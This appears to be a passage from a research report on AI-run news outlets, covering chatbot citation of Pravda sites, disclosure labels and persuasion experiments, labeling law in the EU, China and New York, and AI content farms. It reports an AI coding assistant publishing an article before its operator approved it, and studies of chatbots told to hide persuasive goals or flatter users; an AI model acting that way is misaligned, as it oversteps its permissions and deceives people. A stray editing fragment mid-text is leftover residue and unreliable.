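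*LLMs grooming or data voids?* tests a different explanation, that chatbots cite Pravda when no reliable source has covered the subject. In April 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok the same 13 questions, four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia.

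Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and nearly all of those came from Copilot. All 34 were responses to NewsGuard's questions or to questions about obscure stories, and none were responses to questions about widely debunked claims. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim, although about a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

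The researchers also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get around safeguards, and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. These are fair objections to the 33% figure. Their own 5% figure also depends on the questions they chose, and 13 questions is a small set.

The two explanations conflict less than the dispute suggests. NewsGuard's claim is mainly about what the network's operators intend, while the other researchers are testing what the chatbots do. The researchers reason that successful grooming would make chatbots cite Pravda on all kinds of questions. But an operator who knew that chatbots use whatever sources are available would flood the subjects nobody else covers, and this would produce the same results the researchers found. They acknowledge that someone can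 create a data void artificially. Their method is also better at detecting pages that chatbots find by searching than at detecting any gradual effect on the models' training.

They do show that flooding the web has not let Pravda override good coverage of well-known subjects. They write that a false claim appears only if someone asks a highly specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail. Few people in Manchester or Bern will ask about Armenian laboratories, but thousands of the town's residents have a reason to ask "How much water will the data center use?", which is also a highly specific question about a poorly covered topic. Safeguards against known falsehoods would also do little against an article that gives the correct figure but leaves out the drought.

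Gaps can also open by accident. Faulty security settings at Ballotpedia, an established election reference site with a staff of about 90, had been blocking ChatGPT while the chatbot was relying on the Ballot Brief. In Japan, Miyazaki and Hall found that five AI models from three companies all tended to recommend the Communist Party to left-leaning voters, even though there were other left-leaning parties. They attribute this to the party's unusually open website, at a time when major news organizations were blocking AI companies' access. A local newspaper that blocks chatbots to protect its subscriptions could leave them relying on the company's site for information about the data center.

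### From a citation to a priority

When a chatbot cites an outlet, the citation is better evidence that the outlet can reach readers than that it can set the agenda, because the person asking usually chooses the subject. A newspaper can show a story about the data center to a resident who wanted the football results, but a chatbot generally responds only to questions. NPR asked ChatGPT about affordability, so the answer could affect which candidate someone associated with affordability without making the issue seem more important. NewsGuard's analysts and the researchers who tested the Pravda claims also chose the subjects they asked about.

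Open questions are the main exception. When Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, asked what candidates said about "the biggest issues", the chatbots had to decide which issues those were. A resident who asks what is happening in town this week, or what to consider before voting, also leaves the choice of subjects to the chatbot. If the company's site is the only one publishing every day, its choice of stories could carry over into the answer. This could affect many people, since the article also reports a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information.

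Citation counts can also overstate or understate an outlet's influence. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that contradict their own answers, so a link doesn't prove that the page influenced the text. A chatbot may choose its subjects based on a page it read but didn't cite. Readers may not have noticed most of the 1.7 million references to Smarter.Vote in the answers.

Researchers have begun to record which sources chatbots use to answer questions about elections. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for, found and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races. Two analysts from Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign built a tool that stores chatbots' answers about elections and the sources behind them, according to NOTUS. Neither approach measures which issues people come to think are important after reading the answers.

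To test whether an outlet with few readers can set the agenda, researchers could give residents of many towns a chatbot that searches the web and let them use it as they liked for a month. The first time an AI-run outlet appeared in the chatbot's search results for a resident, the software would randomly assign that resident to one of two equal groups. For one group, it would hide the outlet's pages from the chatbot then and every time they appeared afterward. All residents would answer "What is the most important problem facing this town?" before the month began, at the end of it and some weeks later.

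As in the newsletter experiment, assigning people to groups only once they encounter the outlet keeps the sample to a manageable size. If 10% of residents would normally name the data center and the outlet's pages raise this to 12%, detecting the difference takes about 3,800 people in each group.

The chatbot's records would also show whether the resident or the chatbot first mentioned the data center. If concern rose only among people who had already asked about it, that would suggest the outlet was deepening an existing interest. If concern also rose among people who had asked an open question, the outlet would have helped to set their agenda.

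This experiment would miss any influence through other journalists, because a newspaper that followed up the outlet's story would reach both groups. To measure that influence, researchers could choose two quiet weeks in each of many towns and toss a coin, as King and colleagues did, to decide in which week the AI-run outlet covered a neglected subject, such as the condition of the water pipes. They could then compare the two weeks by how often local journalists wrote about the pipes, how often chatbots mentioned them in reply to the same open question, and how many residents named them as the town's most important problem.

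## Whether readers accept machine-made news and what disclosure changes

A resident who gets the data center site's reporting through a chatbot or a local journalist may never learn that AI agents wrote it. Finding out could affect whether the resident reads the next story, how much they trust the outlet, how biased they think it is, and whether its coverage changes their vote. It could also affect some of these and not others. A resident might avoid the site and distrust its owner, yet still be convinced by one of its articles that electricity bills will not rise.

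### Choosing what to read

Americans tend to pass over stories credited to AI when other news is available. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that vary at random in several features. By averaging over thousands of choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature changes an option's chance of being chosen.

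In this experiment, 2,011 Americans each saw five pairs of invented Facebook posts. Each post came from Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or "AI News", a fictitious outlet that the researchers described as running without human intervention. The byline named a journalist, credited AI or was missing. The subject, the headline's political slant and the number of likes also varied. The same headlines appeared with human and AI bylines, so differences in writing cannot explain the results. Half the participants picked the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half picked the one they would rather read.

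| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan outlet on the participant's side | 64% | 58% |
| AI News | 41% | 45% |
| Partisan outlet on the opposing side | 40% | 42% |

A source that made no difference would score about 50%. Some of the 23-point gap in trust between the top two rows comes from features other than the source itself. AI News never carried a journalist's byline, and the partisan outlets never ran headlines that favored the other party. After adjusting for such features, Zoizner and colleagues estimated that a like-minded outlet had an advantage over AI News of 15 points for trust and 8 points for reading. AI News and the opposing outlet did not differ significantly on either question, even among people who generally trusted AI.

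A journalist's byline raised trust by 11 points and willingness to read by 10, compared with an AI byline. When a like-minded outlet credited a story to AI, participants still trusted it more than they trusted other sources, but they no longer preferred to read it.

These percentages describe choices between two posts, so they don't mean that 45% of people would read AI News. They are also a poor guide to a town where nobody else covers the data center, because residents there would be choosing between an AI-written story and no story.

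The timing of the disclosure also seems to matter. For *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2025) revealed who or what had written the articles only after people had read and rated them. The 599 participants, from German-speaking Switzerland, each read two excerpts of up to 150 words about Swiss politics. One group read articles from the public broadcaster SRF, another read ChatGPT's rewrites of SRF articles, and a third read articles that ChatGPT had written from just a headline and an opening summary. The ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 5.

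| Who wrote the articles | Credibility, before disclosure | Willingness to read on, after disclosure | Willingness to read AI-generated news in future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 3.39 | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT, rewriting a journalist's article | 3.37 | 3.08 | 2.34 |
| ChatGPT, from a headline and summary | 3.38 | 3.18 | 2.46 |

The three groups also gave similar ratings for readability and expertise. This is not entirely reassuring, because in the third group ChatGPT had only the headline and summary to work from. It may therefore have invented some details, yet readers found the results just as credible.

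Learning that AI was involved made the Swiss participants more willing to finish the article, perhaps out of curiosity, but no more willing to read AI-generated news in future. This can be reconciled with the American results, because the Americans had seen only a headline and could pick something else, while the Swiss had already read part of the article and had no alternative in front of them. An AI-run outlet may therefore lose most of its potential readers before they open an article. Any curiosity may also have worn off since the experiment in May 2024.

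Both studies relied on what people said they would do, but a planned field trial involving the Austrian publisher Styria Media Group will record readers' behaviour. *AI in the Newsroom* (Brottrager, 2025) describes the design. Readers of a regional newspaper will receive articles written by journalists, by language models or by both together, all based on the same scientific sources. Some readers will see a journalist's headline above a machine-written article, which helps to separate the appeal of the headline from that of the text.

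The trial is due to run until August 2027. With about ten articles, the researchers expect to detect changes as small as 2% to 3% in reading time and about 10% in clicks. Reading time and clicks are the main outcomes, so the trial is unlikely to show whether the articles change readers' opinions. The public registration doesn't mention labels disclosing machine authorship. If readers don't know which articles are machine-written, the results will show how well the writing holds their attention, but not how disclosure affects them.

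### Trust in the outlet and belief in the article

People can think less of a publisher and still believe what it publishes. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon asked 1,483 Americans to each read one of three articles by HeyWire AI, a start-up that sells automated news. The articles covered the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, and all carried the name of an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. Some versions had a label disclosing the use of AI, and some ended with a list of links to the original sources.

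The label lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, or about 0.17 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on how accurate or fair readers thought the article was. The true effect on trust could be somewhat larger, because the name "Intelligent Press" may have made some people in the unlabeled group suspect AI. Nearly a fifth of the commenters in that group mentioned it.

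The label reduced trust mainly among people who already trusted the news and knew more about how journalists work. It made no difference among people who distrusted the news. An unfamiliar site that presents itself as an alternative to the local newspaper might well attract such readers, in which case a label would do little to reduce trust in the site.

Adding the list of sources largely removed the penalty. Honest outlets could list their sources to earn back some trust, and readers who follow the links can check the reporting. But a source list does little to prevent slant, because the data center company's site could link to a dozen genuine documents and leave out the one about the drought.

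More than 80% of participants wanted news organizations to disclose their use of AI. Toff and Simon describe a dilemma in which publishers that meet this demand lose some of their readers' trust. A publisher that hides its use of AI avoids that loss unless someone finds out.

The wording of a label may also mislead readers. Gilardi and colleagues cite research showing that people who see a headline labeled as AI-generated tend to assume that AI did nearly all the work. That assumption is correct for an outlet that publishes automatically but unfair to a reporter who used software to polish a draft, and readers can't tell the two apart if both carry the same label.

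### Whether a machine seems less biased

People can distrust AI without thinking it takes sides. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) found that people trusted human journalists more than AI ones but considered the AI journalists less biased. Researchers often explain this by the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine is neutral because it has no opinions or interests. A resident could expect a program to get facts wrong but think it has no reason to favor the data center.

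The evidence for this effect is mixed. The label in Toff and Simon's study did not make articles seem fairer. Gilardi and colleagues cite experiments in which readers found AI-written news less biased, but the advantage shrank once readers knew that AI had written it. In the conjoint experiment, AI News had no advantage over an openly partisan outlet from the other side, despite any reputation AI may have for neutrality.

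Where people assume AI-written news is neutral, an "AI-generated" label could even help the data center company, because a few residents may conclude that nobody had a motive to slant the coverage.

### Whether a label weakens persuasion

The best direct evidence on written messages suggests that an AI label has little effect on how much they persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the third who wrote it.

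On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Almost everyone in the AI group believed the label, so disbelief can't explain the lack of a significant effect.

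This result may not fully apply to news, for two reasons. The label called the model an "expert", which may have offset some of the distrust that a plain label would cause. The researchers also deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, so the experiment is more relevant to a local dispute over a data center than to a presidential election. The label did matter for older participants, whose views moved about 3 points less when they thought AI had written the message than when they thought a human expert had.

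*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were credited to AI than to a human. This seems to contradict the finding of Gallegos and colleagues, but they measured support before and after reading, which tests persuasion better than asking people how persuasive an argument is. In Wang and colleagues' study, an AI label on articles about universal basic income likewise lowered perceived accuracy but not support for the policy.

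*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label modeled on the European Union's with a more informative one. Shortly before the EU's rules took effect, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies.

| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
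| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference to how persuasive the chatbot was. Its persuasive effect fell by half when participants were told that it was trying to persuade them, how it would do so and that it had instructions to hide this. Participants who saw this fuller disclosure argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and favored stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

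The label failed in this case because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI, so it gave them almost no new information. A label on a news article, by contrast, would give many readers new information. When Gallegos and colleagues named no author, 39% of readers thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. Yet the label still didn't reduce persuasion in that experiment.

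Information about political bias has a clearer effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on a question such as whether rent control is beneficial. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then tried to change the participants' minds over three rounds of conversation.

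Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (plausible range 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their position dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who had read the warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests that it led them to look for flaws rather than stop listening.

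Even so, ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its effect on people who had just read that it was biased against their side. ChatGPT had instructions to remain truthful, so the warning also made people less receptive to a largely accurate correction. The data center company could use the same tactic against an honest AI-run outlet by claiming that the outlet's model leans left.

Both experiments involved conversations, in which a suspicious person can challenge the AI, whereas someone reading an article cannot. It is unclear whether a warning would therefore affect readers less, because they cannot test their doubts, or more, because the AI cannot respond to those doubts.

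### How trust can fall while persuasion survives

A label can reduce trust in an outlet without making its articles less persuasive, partly because a reader can find an argument sound whoever made it. Trust also depends on the reader's judgment of the outlet's work in general, including stories they haven't seen. If an article explains that the data center will pay a fixed share of the town's grid upgrades, a resident can see why this might keep bills down without trusting the author. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may have especially little effect on how persuasive AI-written messages are, because these messages tend to rely on evidence and logic. A label might weaken a message built on personal experience more, since a machine has no experiences to recount.

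Residents who knew that the data center company paid for the article would have a reason to doubt this particular argument, but knowing only that a machine wrote it doesn't help them decide which claims to check.

Warnings don't always work, even when they describe a specific problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that flattered its users. A plain AI label changed nothing. Labels that disclosed the flattery lowered trust and made the system seem less objective, but had limited effect on whether its advice influenced people.

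The size of the experiments could also explain some of the apparent gap between labels' effects on trust and on persuasion. Toff and Simon's label reduced trust by about 7%, from 5.9 to 5.5. If labels reduced persuasion by the same proportion, the 9.74-point shift that Gallegos and colleagues found would have been about 0.7 points smaller, a difference their experiment was too small to detect reliably. Their results therefore rule out a large reduction in persuasion, but not a small one.

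Persuasion experiments can also miss a label's effect on who reads an article, because they show the text to everyone. Suppose 1,000 residents would open an unlabeled story and it would change the minds of 100. If a label stops 200 of them from opening the story, and it is just as persuasive to the other 800, it will change 80 minds. A persuasion experiment would find no effect from the label, even though the label reduced the number of people persuaded by 20%.

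Labels may therefore matter most where readers have plenty of alternatives, and would matter less when a story comes through a chatbot, because the person asking never chose the outlet.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's duty to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, in force since August, clearly covers local news. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a newspaper website's AI-generated summary of an article about a town council decision. The duty also applies behind a paywall if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read the text. Readers must be able to notice the label when they first see the article, so a sentence in the terms of use is not enough. Articles generated before 2 August 2026 do not need a label.

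A resident who asks a chatbot about the data center should know that they are talking to an AI. But the disclosure duty for published text does not cover a chatbot's private answers, so it does not require the chatbot to say that its source was also machine-written.

The companies that supply generative AI have a separate duty to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission. These marks could eventually help platforms find unlabeled articles, although rewriting a text can remove the marks. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement.

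China's rules go further in some respects. The *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check for signs of it and add a notice if they find any. The measures forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge labels. They have no exception like the EU's for text that an editor has reviewed.

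text's source titles, if any, and there are none.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026 and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. Her approval is not confirmed, so this report treats the bill as a proposal. It would require news organizations operating in the state to put disclaimers on content "substantially or wholly generated" by AI, according to the Writers Guild of America, East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026). The guild, a writers' union, supports the bill. The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026) reports an important exemption for content eligible for copyright registration.

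American copyright protects only what a human has created, so New York's exemption would depend on how much a person contributed to the text, while the EU's depends on whether a person checked it. An editor who verifies every fact in an AI-written article but changes nothing could publish it without a label in the EU, but would probably need a disclaimer in New York. Rewriting the article thoroughly without checking the facts might qualify for the exemption in New York but not in the EU.

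### A signed outlet and a covert one

Two hypothetical outlets make the differences clearer. The first outlet's owner openly signs every story, as Merket does at RuntimeWire, but publishes most of them without reading them. The second outlet uses invented reporters and hides its owner, much as The Wire by Acutus did. The table assumes that each set of rules applies to both outlets.

| Rules | One-person outlet that signs every story | Covert outlet |
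|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must label stories on public matters that the owner has not properly reviewed | Must label them too, but can meet this duty without naming its owner |
| China's labeling measures | Must label AI-generated stories, whether or not the owner has reviewed them | Must label them; platforms should add a notice if they detect AI |
| New York's bill | Would need a disclaimer unless the owner's own contribution made the story eligible for copyright | Would need a disclaimer on the same terms |

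Signing a story does not satisfy any of these rules by itself. In the EU, it can help to establish who holds editorial responsibility, but the owner must also have reviewed the text or exercised real control over it. In New York, signing a machine's work would not make a person its author. A byline can also mislead readers. In the conjoint experiment, a journalist's name made people more willing to trust and read a post, so an owner who signs machine-written articles without reading or labelling them may receive credit for work that no human did.

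In China, the signed outlet would face a larger obstacle than labeling. Publishing news online there requires a license that private individuals cannot obtain.

The covert outlet would have to label its articles under all three sets of rules, but its owner has a strong incentive to ignore them. To enforce the rules, regulators would need to recognize that AI wrote the articles and then find out who published them. They may be unable to collect a fine if the owner lives in a country that will not cooperate. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the European rules can improve transparency and accountability but cannot address the broader threats to democracy by themselves.

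Labeling could give a small advantage to outlets that hide their use of AI. If honest outlets label their articles and lose some trust, readers may come to assume that journalists wrote the unlabeled ones. How much this matters depends on how often regulators and platforms catch outlets that break labeling rules.

In the experiments, disclosing a message's purpose reduced persuasion the most, but an AI label leaves the purpose out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors. The data center site would then carry a notice that the company pays for the coverage and has instructed its agents to favor the project. Nobody seems to have tested such a notice on AI-written news, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment can't show whether naming the sponsor would be enough without quoting the instructions.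 They warn that the disclosure depends on what the operator reports, so they recommend making it binding and open to audit.

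## Whether automated outlets improve or damage the supply of news

An AI-run outlet could affect how much people in its town know even if it labels every story as AI-generated, names its owner and changes nobody's opinion. It might report on council meetings that no journalist attends. It might also publish errors faster than anyone can correct them, or take subscribers from the last local newspaper. Operators and critics disagree mainly about which of these effects is larger.

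### Meetings that no reporter attends

Operators begin their case with towns that have lost their newspapers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating Local News* describes a plan to replace those newspapers on a large scale. Paul Allen, a cofounder of the genealogy site Ancestry.com, started Citizen Portal in 2023 to collect transcripts of public meetings and government documents. In October 2026 he launched Daily News, which lets people run a publication about their town and fill it with AI-written articles based on that material.

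Daily News has 45 titles. In 34 of them a human editor chooses how many of the decisions to make, and the other 11 carry a notice that they have no local editor yet. The software also seeks advertising from local businesses and makes clips for social media. Allen told the magazine that 210 people had applied to edit a paper and that he expected to cover thousands of communities within months.

Software can process the recording of every meeting in a county the same night, which no small newsroom could do. Speed is also more useful here than it was for RuntimeWire's scoop, because a resident who learns about a hearing on the data center a few days earlier may still be able to attend.

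Daily News charges editors a low fee, but it may still be too high for the smallest towns. An editor pays at least $299 a month and, once subscriptions have covered that, gives the company half of any further revenue. At $5 a month per reader, covering the minimum fee would take 60 subscribers. South Shore News, which uses AI to report on government meetings in 19 communities near Boston, has 350 paying subscribers, according to the media writer Dan Kennedy. That is about 18 per community, and 18 subscribers would each have to pay more than $16 a month to cover the Daily News fee.

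Some operators put more of their own work into the reporting. The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They’re Trying to Build* (2026) describes Tucson Daily Brief, which Nicholas De Leon, a reporter at Consumer Reports, built in his spare time. His software transcribes meeting audio and drafts a report, which he checks against the transcript before approving. When readers wanted to know whether Costco was coming to a nearby town, he called the town, the developer and Costco himself. A system that works only from transcripts could not have covered the question until someone raised it at a meeting.

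The benefit also depends on where these outlets open. Hutchins (2026), in *AI 'newsroom' coming to your town in Colorado?*, reports that Daily News has been looking for editors in Aurora and Ouray, which already have local newspapers. One editor runs its editions in San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland, which also have plenty of journalists. In a town with no reporter, even a mediocre account of a council meeting adds to the supply of news. In Ouray, a cheaper rival might take some of the subscriptions and advertising that pay for the existing paper's reporting. Kennedy argues that AI-generated coverage undermines people trying to do local news properly, but it's unclear how many subscribers, if any, existing papers have lost to it.

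### Less partisan wording

Operators also hope that software will write more neutrally than people do. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* provides some evidence for this. The researchers used the summary features in three web browsers, each of which summarized the same 13,777 political articles. The articles came from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning American outlets. Language models then scored the articles and summaries for political bias and checked the summaries' accuracy.

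In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. The browsers differed considerably in accuracy and in how they treated political bias.

| Browser | Sentences the article supported | Summaries scored as politically neutral | Left-leaning articles given a less biased summary | Right-leaning articles given a less biased summary |
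|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 88.3% | 74.8% | 34% | 53% |
| Google Chrome | 76.6% | 67.9% | 30% | 28% |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 62.7% | 21% | 19% |

Since 60.8% of the original articles were already neutral, Comet made very little difference overall. Edge made the most difference, but it toned down right-leaning articles much more often than left-leaning ones. A reader who relied on Edge would therefore see less bias, but a larger share of the remaining bias would be left-leaning.

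Summaries of neutral articles sometimes leaned toward the outlet's side. About 6% of the neutral articles from left-leaning outlets received left-leaning summaries, and almost none received right-leaning ones. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. The researchers think the outlet's leaning may have influenced the software, but they caution that the articles may have differed. For example, an article slightly to the right of center might score as neutral, while a summary that leaves out its qualifications scores as right-leaning.

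The model's scores for ideological bias matched a human's only 80% of the time on a sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries. But random scoring errors would make summaries appear to drift in both directions, so they don't easily explain why nearly all the drift was toward the outlet's side.

This drift matters for AI-run outlets that mostly rewrite other people's stories, because some of their sources' slant could survive or grow. The browsers also had an easier task than a newsroom, since someone else had already chosen the story and no owner had told the software which side to favor. The study is good evidence that a language model can soften partisan wording, which fits the experiments with rewritten headlines, but it can't show that an outlet's overall coverage would be balanced.

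### How much machine-written news there is

Critics worry most about scale, which is hard to measure. Gorchinskaya's database lists about 30 AI-run newsrooms. NewsGuard's tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), listed 3,006 AI content farms on 17 March 2026. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reported in July that one investigator had identified more than 15,000 such sites in French alone.

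The last two figures must differ in what they include or how thorough the search was, because growth between March and July can't explain the gap. NewsGuard was finding 300 to 500 new sites a month, which would have added at most about 2,000 by July. NewsGuard uses software from Pangram Labs to find sites with a substantial amount of AI text, and its analysts then remove false positives.

NewsGuard's total had more than doubled in a year, an average of at least 125 new sites a month. The much faster recent rate could mean that people are creating more sites, that the new detection system is finding more of them, or both. If that rate continued, the total would have reached roughly 5,600 to 7,300 by early December, without subtracting any sites that closed.

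Counts of sites also miss AI text in established newspapers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran articles from 1,528 newspapers through Pangram's detector. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) compared several AI detectors on a newer sample of news articles and opinion pieces. Two other studies, Chavda's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), looked at the web as a whole.

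| Source | Sample | Date of sample | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 186,507 American newspaper articles | June to September 2025 | 9.1% |
| *Frontier models need only one text* | 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces | 10–11 November 2026 | 18.8% |
| Chavda | 10,000 webpages | July 2026 | About 10% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | More than 5 million webpages | 2019 to August 2026 | Nearly 25% by the end |

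The figures in the first two rows come from different versions of Pangram, and the 2026 articles were used to test detectors, so they may not represent the American press. The two rows therefore don't prove that AI text in newspapers doubled in a year. The two figures for the web differ partly because Chavda counts pages that AI appears to have written or substantially edited, while the higher figure covers any page containing AI-generated text and adjusts for the detectors' mistakes.

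AI text was more common on webpages at the edges of the network of links than on those at its center, so most people may see less of it than the totals suggest. That is less reassuring for local news, because the only page about a town's water supply could easily be obscure.

Newspapers show a similar pattern. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. The rate was above 15% at two newspaper chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and below 1% at Hearst. For articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, the rate was 31%. Machine translation probably doesn't explain most of that 31%, because when Russell and colleagues translated human-written articles by machine, the detector generally still classed them as human.

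In 2025, then, a Spanish-speaking reader of a small newspaper was far more likely to encounter machine-written news than a subscriber to a large national one. Few would have known, since only seven of 200 flagged articles the researchers checked disclosed AI use. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, which sells the detector, but a rival detector's results matched its own on 88% of a test set.

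### Errors at volume

Russell and colleagues also fact-checked by hand 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic or date, in 41% of the articles classed as AI-generated and 5% of those classed as human-written.

If the error rates applied to every newspaper article in the study, human journalists would still have produced most of the faulty ones. Out of every 10,000 articles, about 520 were fully AI-generated and 9,090 were human-written. About 215 of the AI-generated articles and 450 of the human-written ones would contain a faulty claim. The two numbers would be equal if AI wrote about 11% of articles.

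Part of the eightfold difference in error rates may come from weaker editing rather than the software. AI text was more common at small newspapers, which probably have fewer editors to catch anyone's mistakes. The articles also date from the summer of 2025, and newer models may invent less. But the problem had not disappeared by early 2026, when the researchers who tested AI browsers examined 90 summaries. They found nine completely made-up claims, each in a different summary, which means that about 1% of the sentences but a tenth of the summaries were affected.

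An outlet that published 21 stories a day with the same failure rate would publish about two fabrications a day unless its checks caught them. A human editor can fix errors or add new ones, but has limited time. In Tucson, an error got past De Leon, a careful operator, when a coding assistant published his feature about possible school closures before he had approved it. The article named a school that was no longer on the district's list. De Leon took the story down and later published a new version at the same web address, but he didn't tell readers on that page about the first one. The assistant now needs his permission to change any public page.

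Even close checking can miss errors. De Leon's transcription software can mangle Spanish-language names, and comparing a draft with the transcript won't reveal a mistake that appears in both. To catch the mistake, he would have to listen to the recording or already know the name.

### Bought titles and replaced reporters

A new AI-run site has no reputation, but its owner can acquire one by buying an existing publication. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which bought struggling publications and filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. They found plagiarism, fabricated reporting and invented authors with false credentials. Former insiders told them that the company had fired a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it adopted AI.

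In 2025 Brown Brothers Media announced that its network had passed 50 million page views a month. Outsiders can't easily verify this figure, but it would be more than 400 times the monthly readership that RuntimeWire reported. The company's acquired titles included *Space Daily*, *VegOut* and *Silicon Canals*, and their articles often appeared at the top of Google News' personalized "For You" page. This seriously weakens the argument that automated outlets can't find readers. The company didn't have to build an audience from nothing because it could use the reputations its titles had earned under previous owners.

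The arrangement also proved fragile. Dupré and Christian report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) that the network stopped publishing within two weeks of their investigation. Most of its traffic seemed to come from Google, which had taken no lasting action when the reporters first asked about the sites but appeared to act after the story came out. Achieving even this halt, which may be temporary, took human reporters months of investigation.

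The business publication Quartz, which the Canadian software company Redbrick bought in 2025, is a milder case. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) found that a single writer, Cris Tolomia, had at least 52 articles on the site on 8 October 2026, or about one every nine minutes over an eight-hour day. Their subjects ranged from dog breeds to cybersecurity. Most of the articles rewrote other publications' work, and nobody could do much original reporting at that speed.

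But Quartz also publishes newsletters that appear to contain original journalism, and it recently released a six-part investigative podcast about AI. Traffic from search engines and social media has fallen sharply, so Redbrick may see little point in paying reporters to write for the website. The cheap articles could support some original reporting if they help fund the podcast, but they could also damage the reputation that sells the newsletters if readers judge Quartz by its website.

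At cryptocurrency news sites, AI seems to be replacing reporters more directly. *Crypto news sites using AI to produce content* (Roush, 2026) quotes an investigation by Waugh for the news-industry publication Press Gazette. A byline called "Decrypt Agent" appeared on the site Decrypt in March 2026, and the site laid off several writers in July. By 20 October, the agent had written 625 articles. Crypto News also appears to have replaced staff with AI reporters.

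The order of events at Decrypt suggests that AI replaced staff but doesn't prove it. Many cryptocurrency sites have been cutting staff, and Decrypt might have laid off the same people without AI. In that case, the software preserved some coverage that would otherwise have disappeared. A case at another company, Clickout Media, is harder to explain that way. In *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*, Waugh (2026) reports that an AI reporter continued publishing under a journalist's byline after the company fired them. Readers who trusted that journalist would have had no reason to suspect a change.

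### Shared sources and shared owners

Another criticism is that more outlets will not mean more variety. If a hundred outlets use the same model, they may all overlook the same stories, and the models that Khan and colleagues tested tended to prefer the same news sources. But news was already repetitive before language models. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) analyzed 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of these came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

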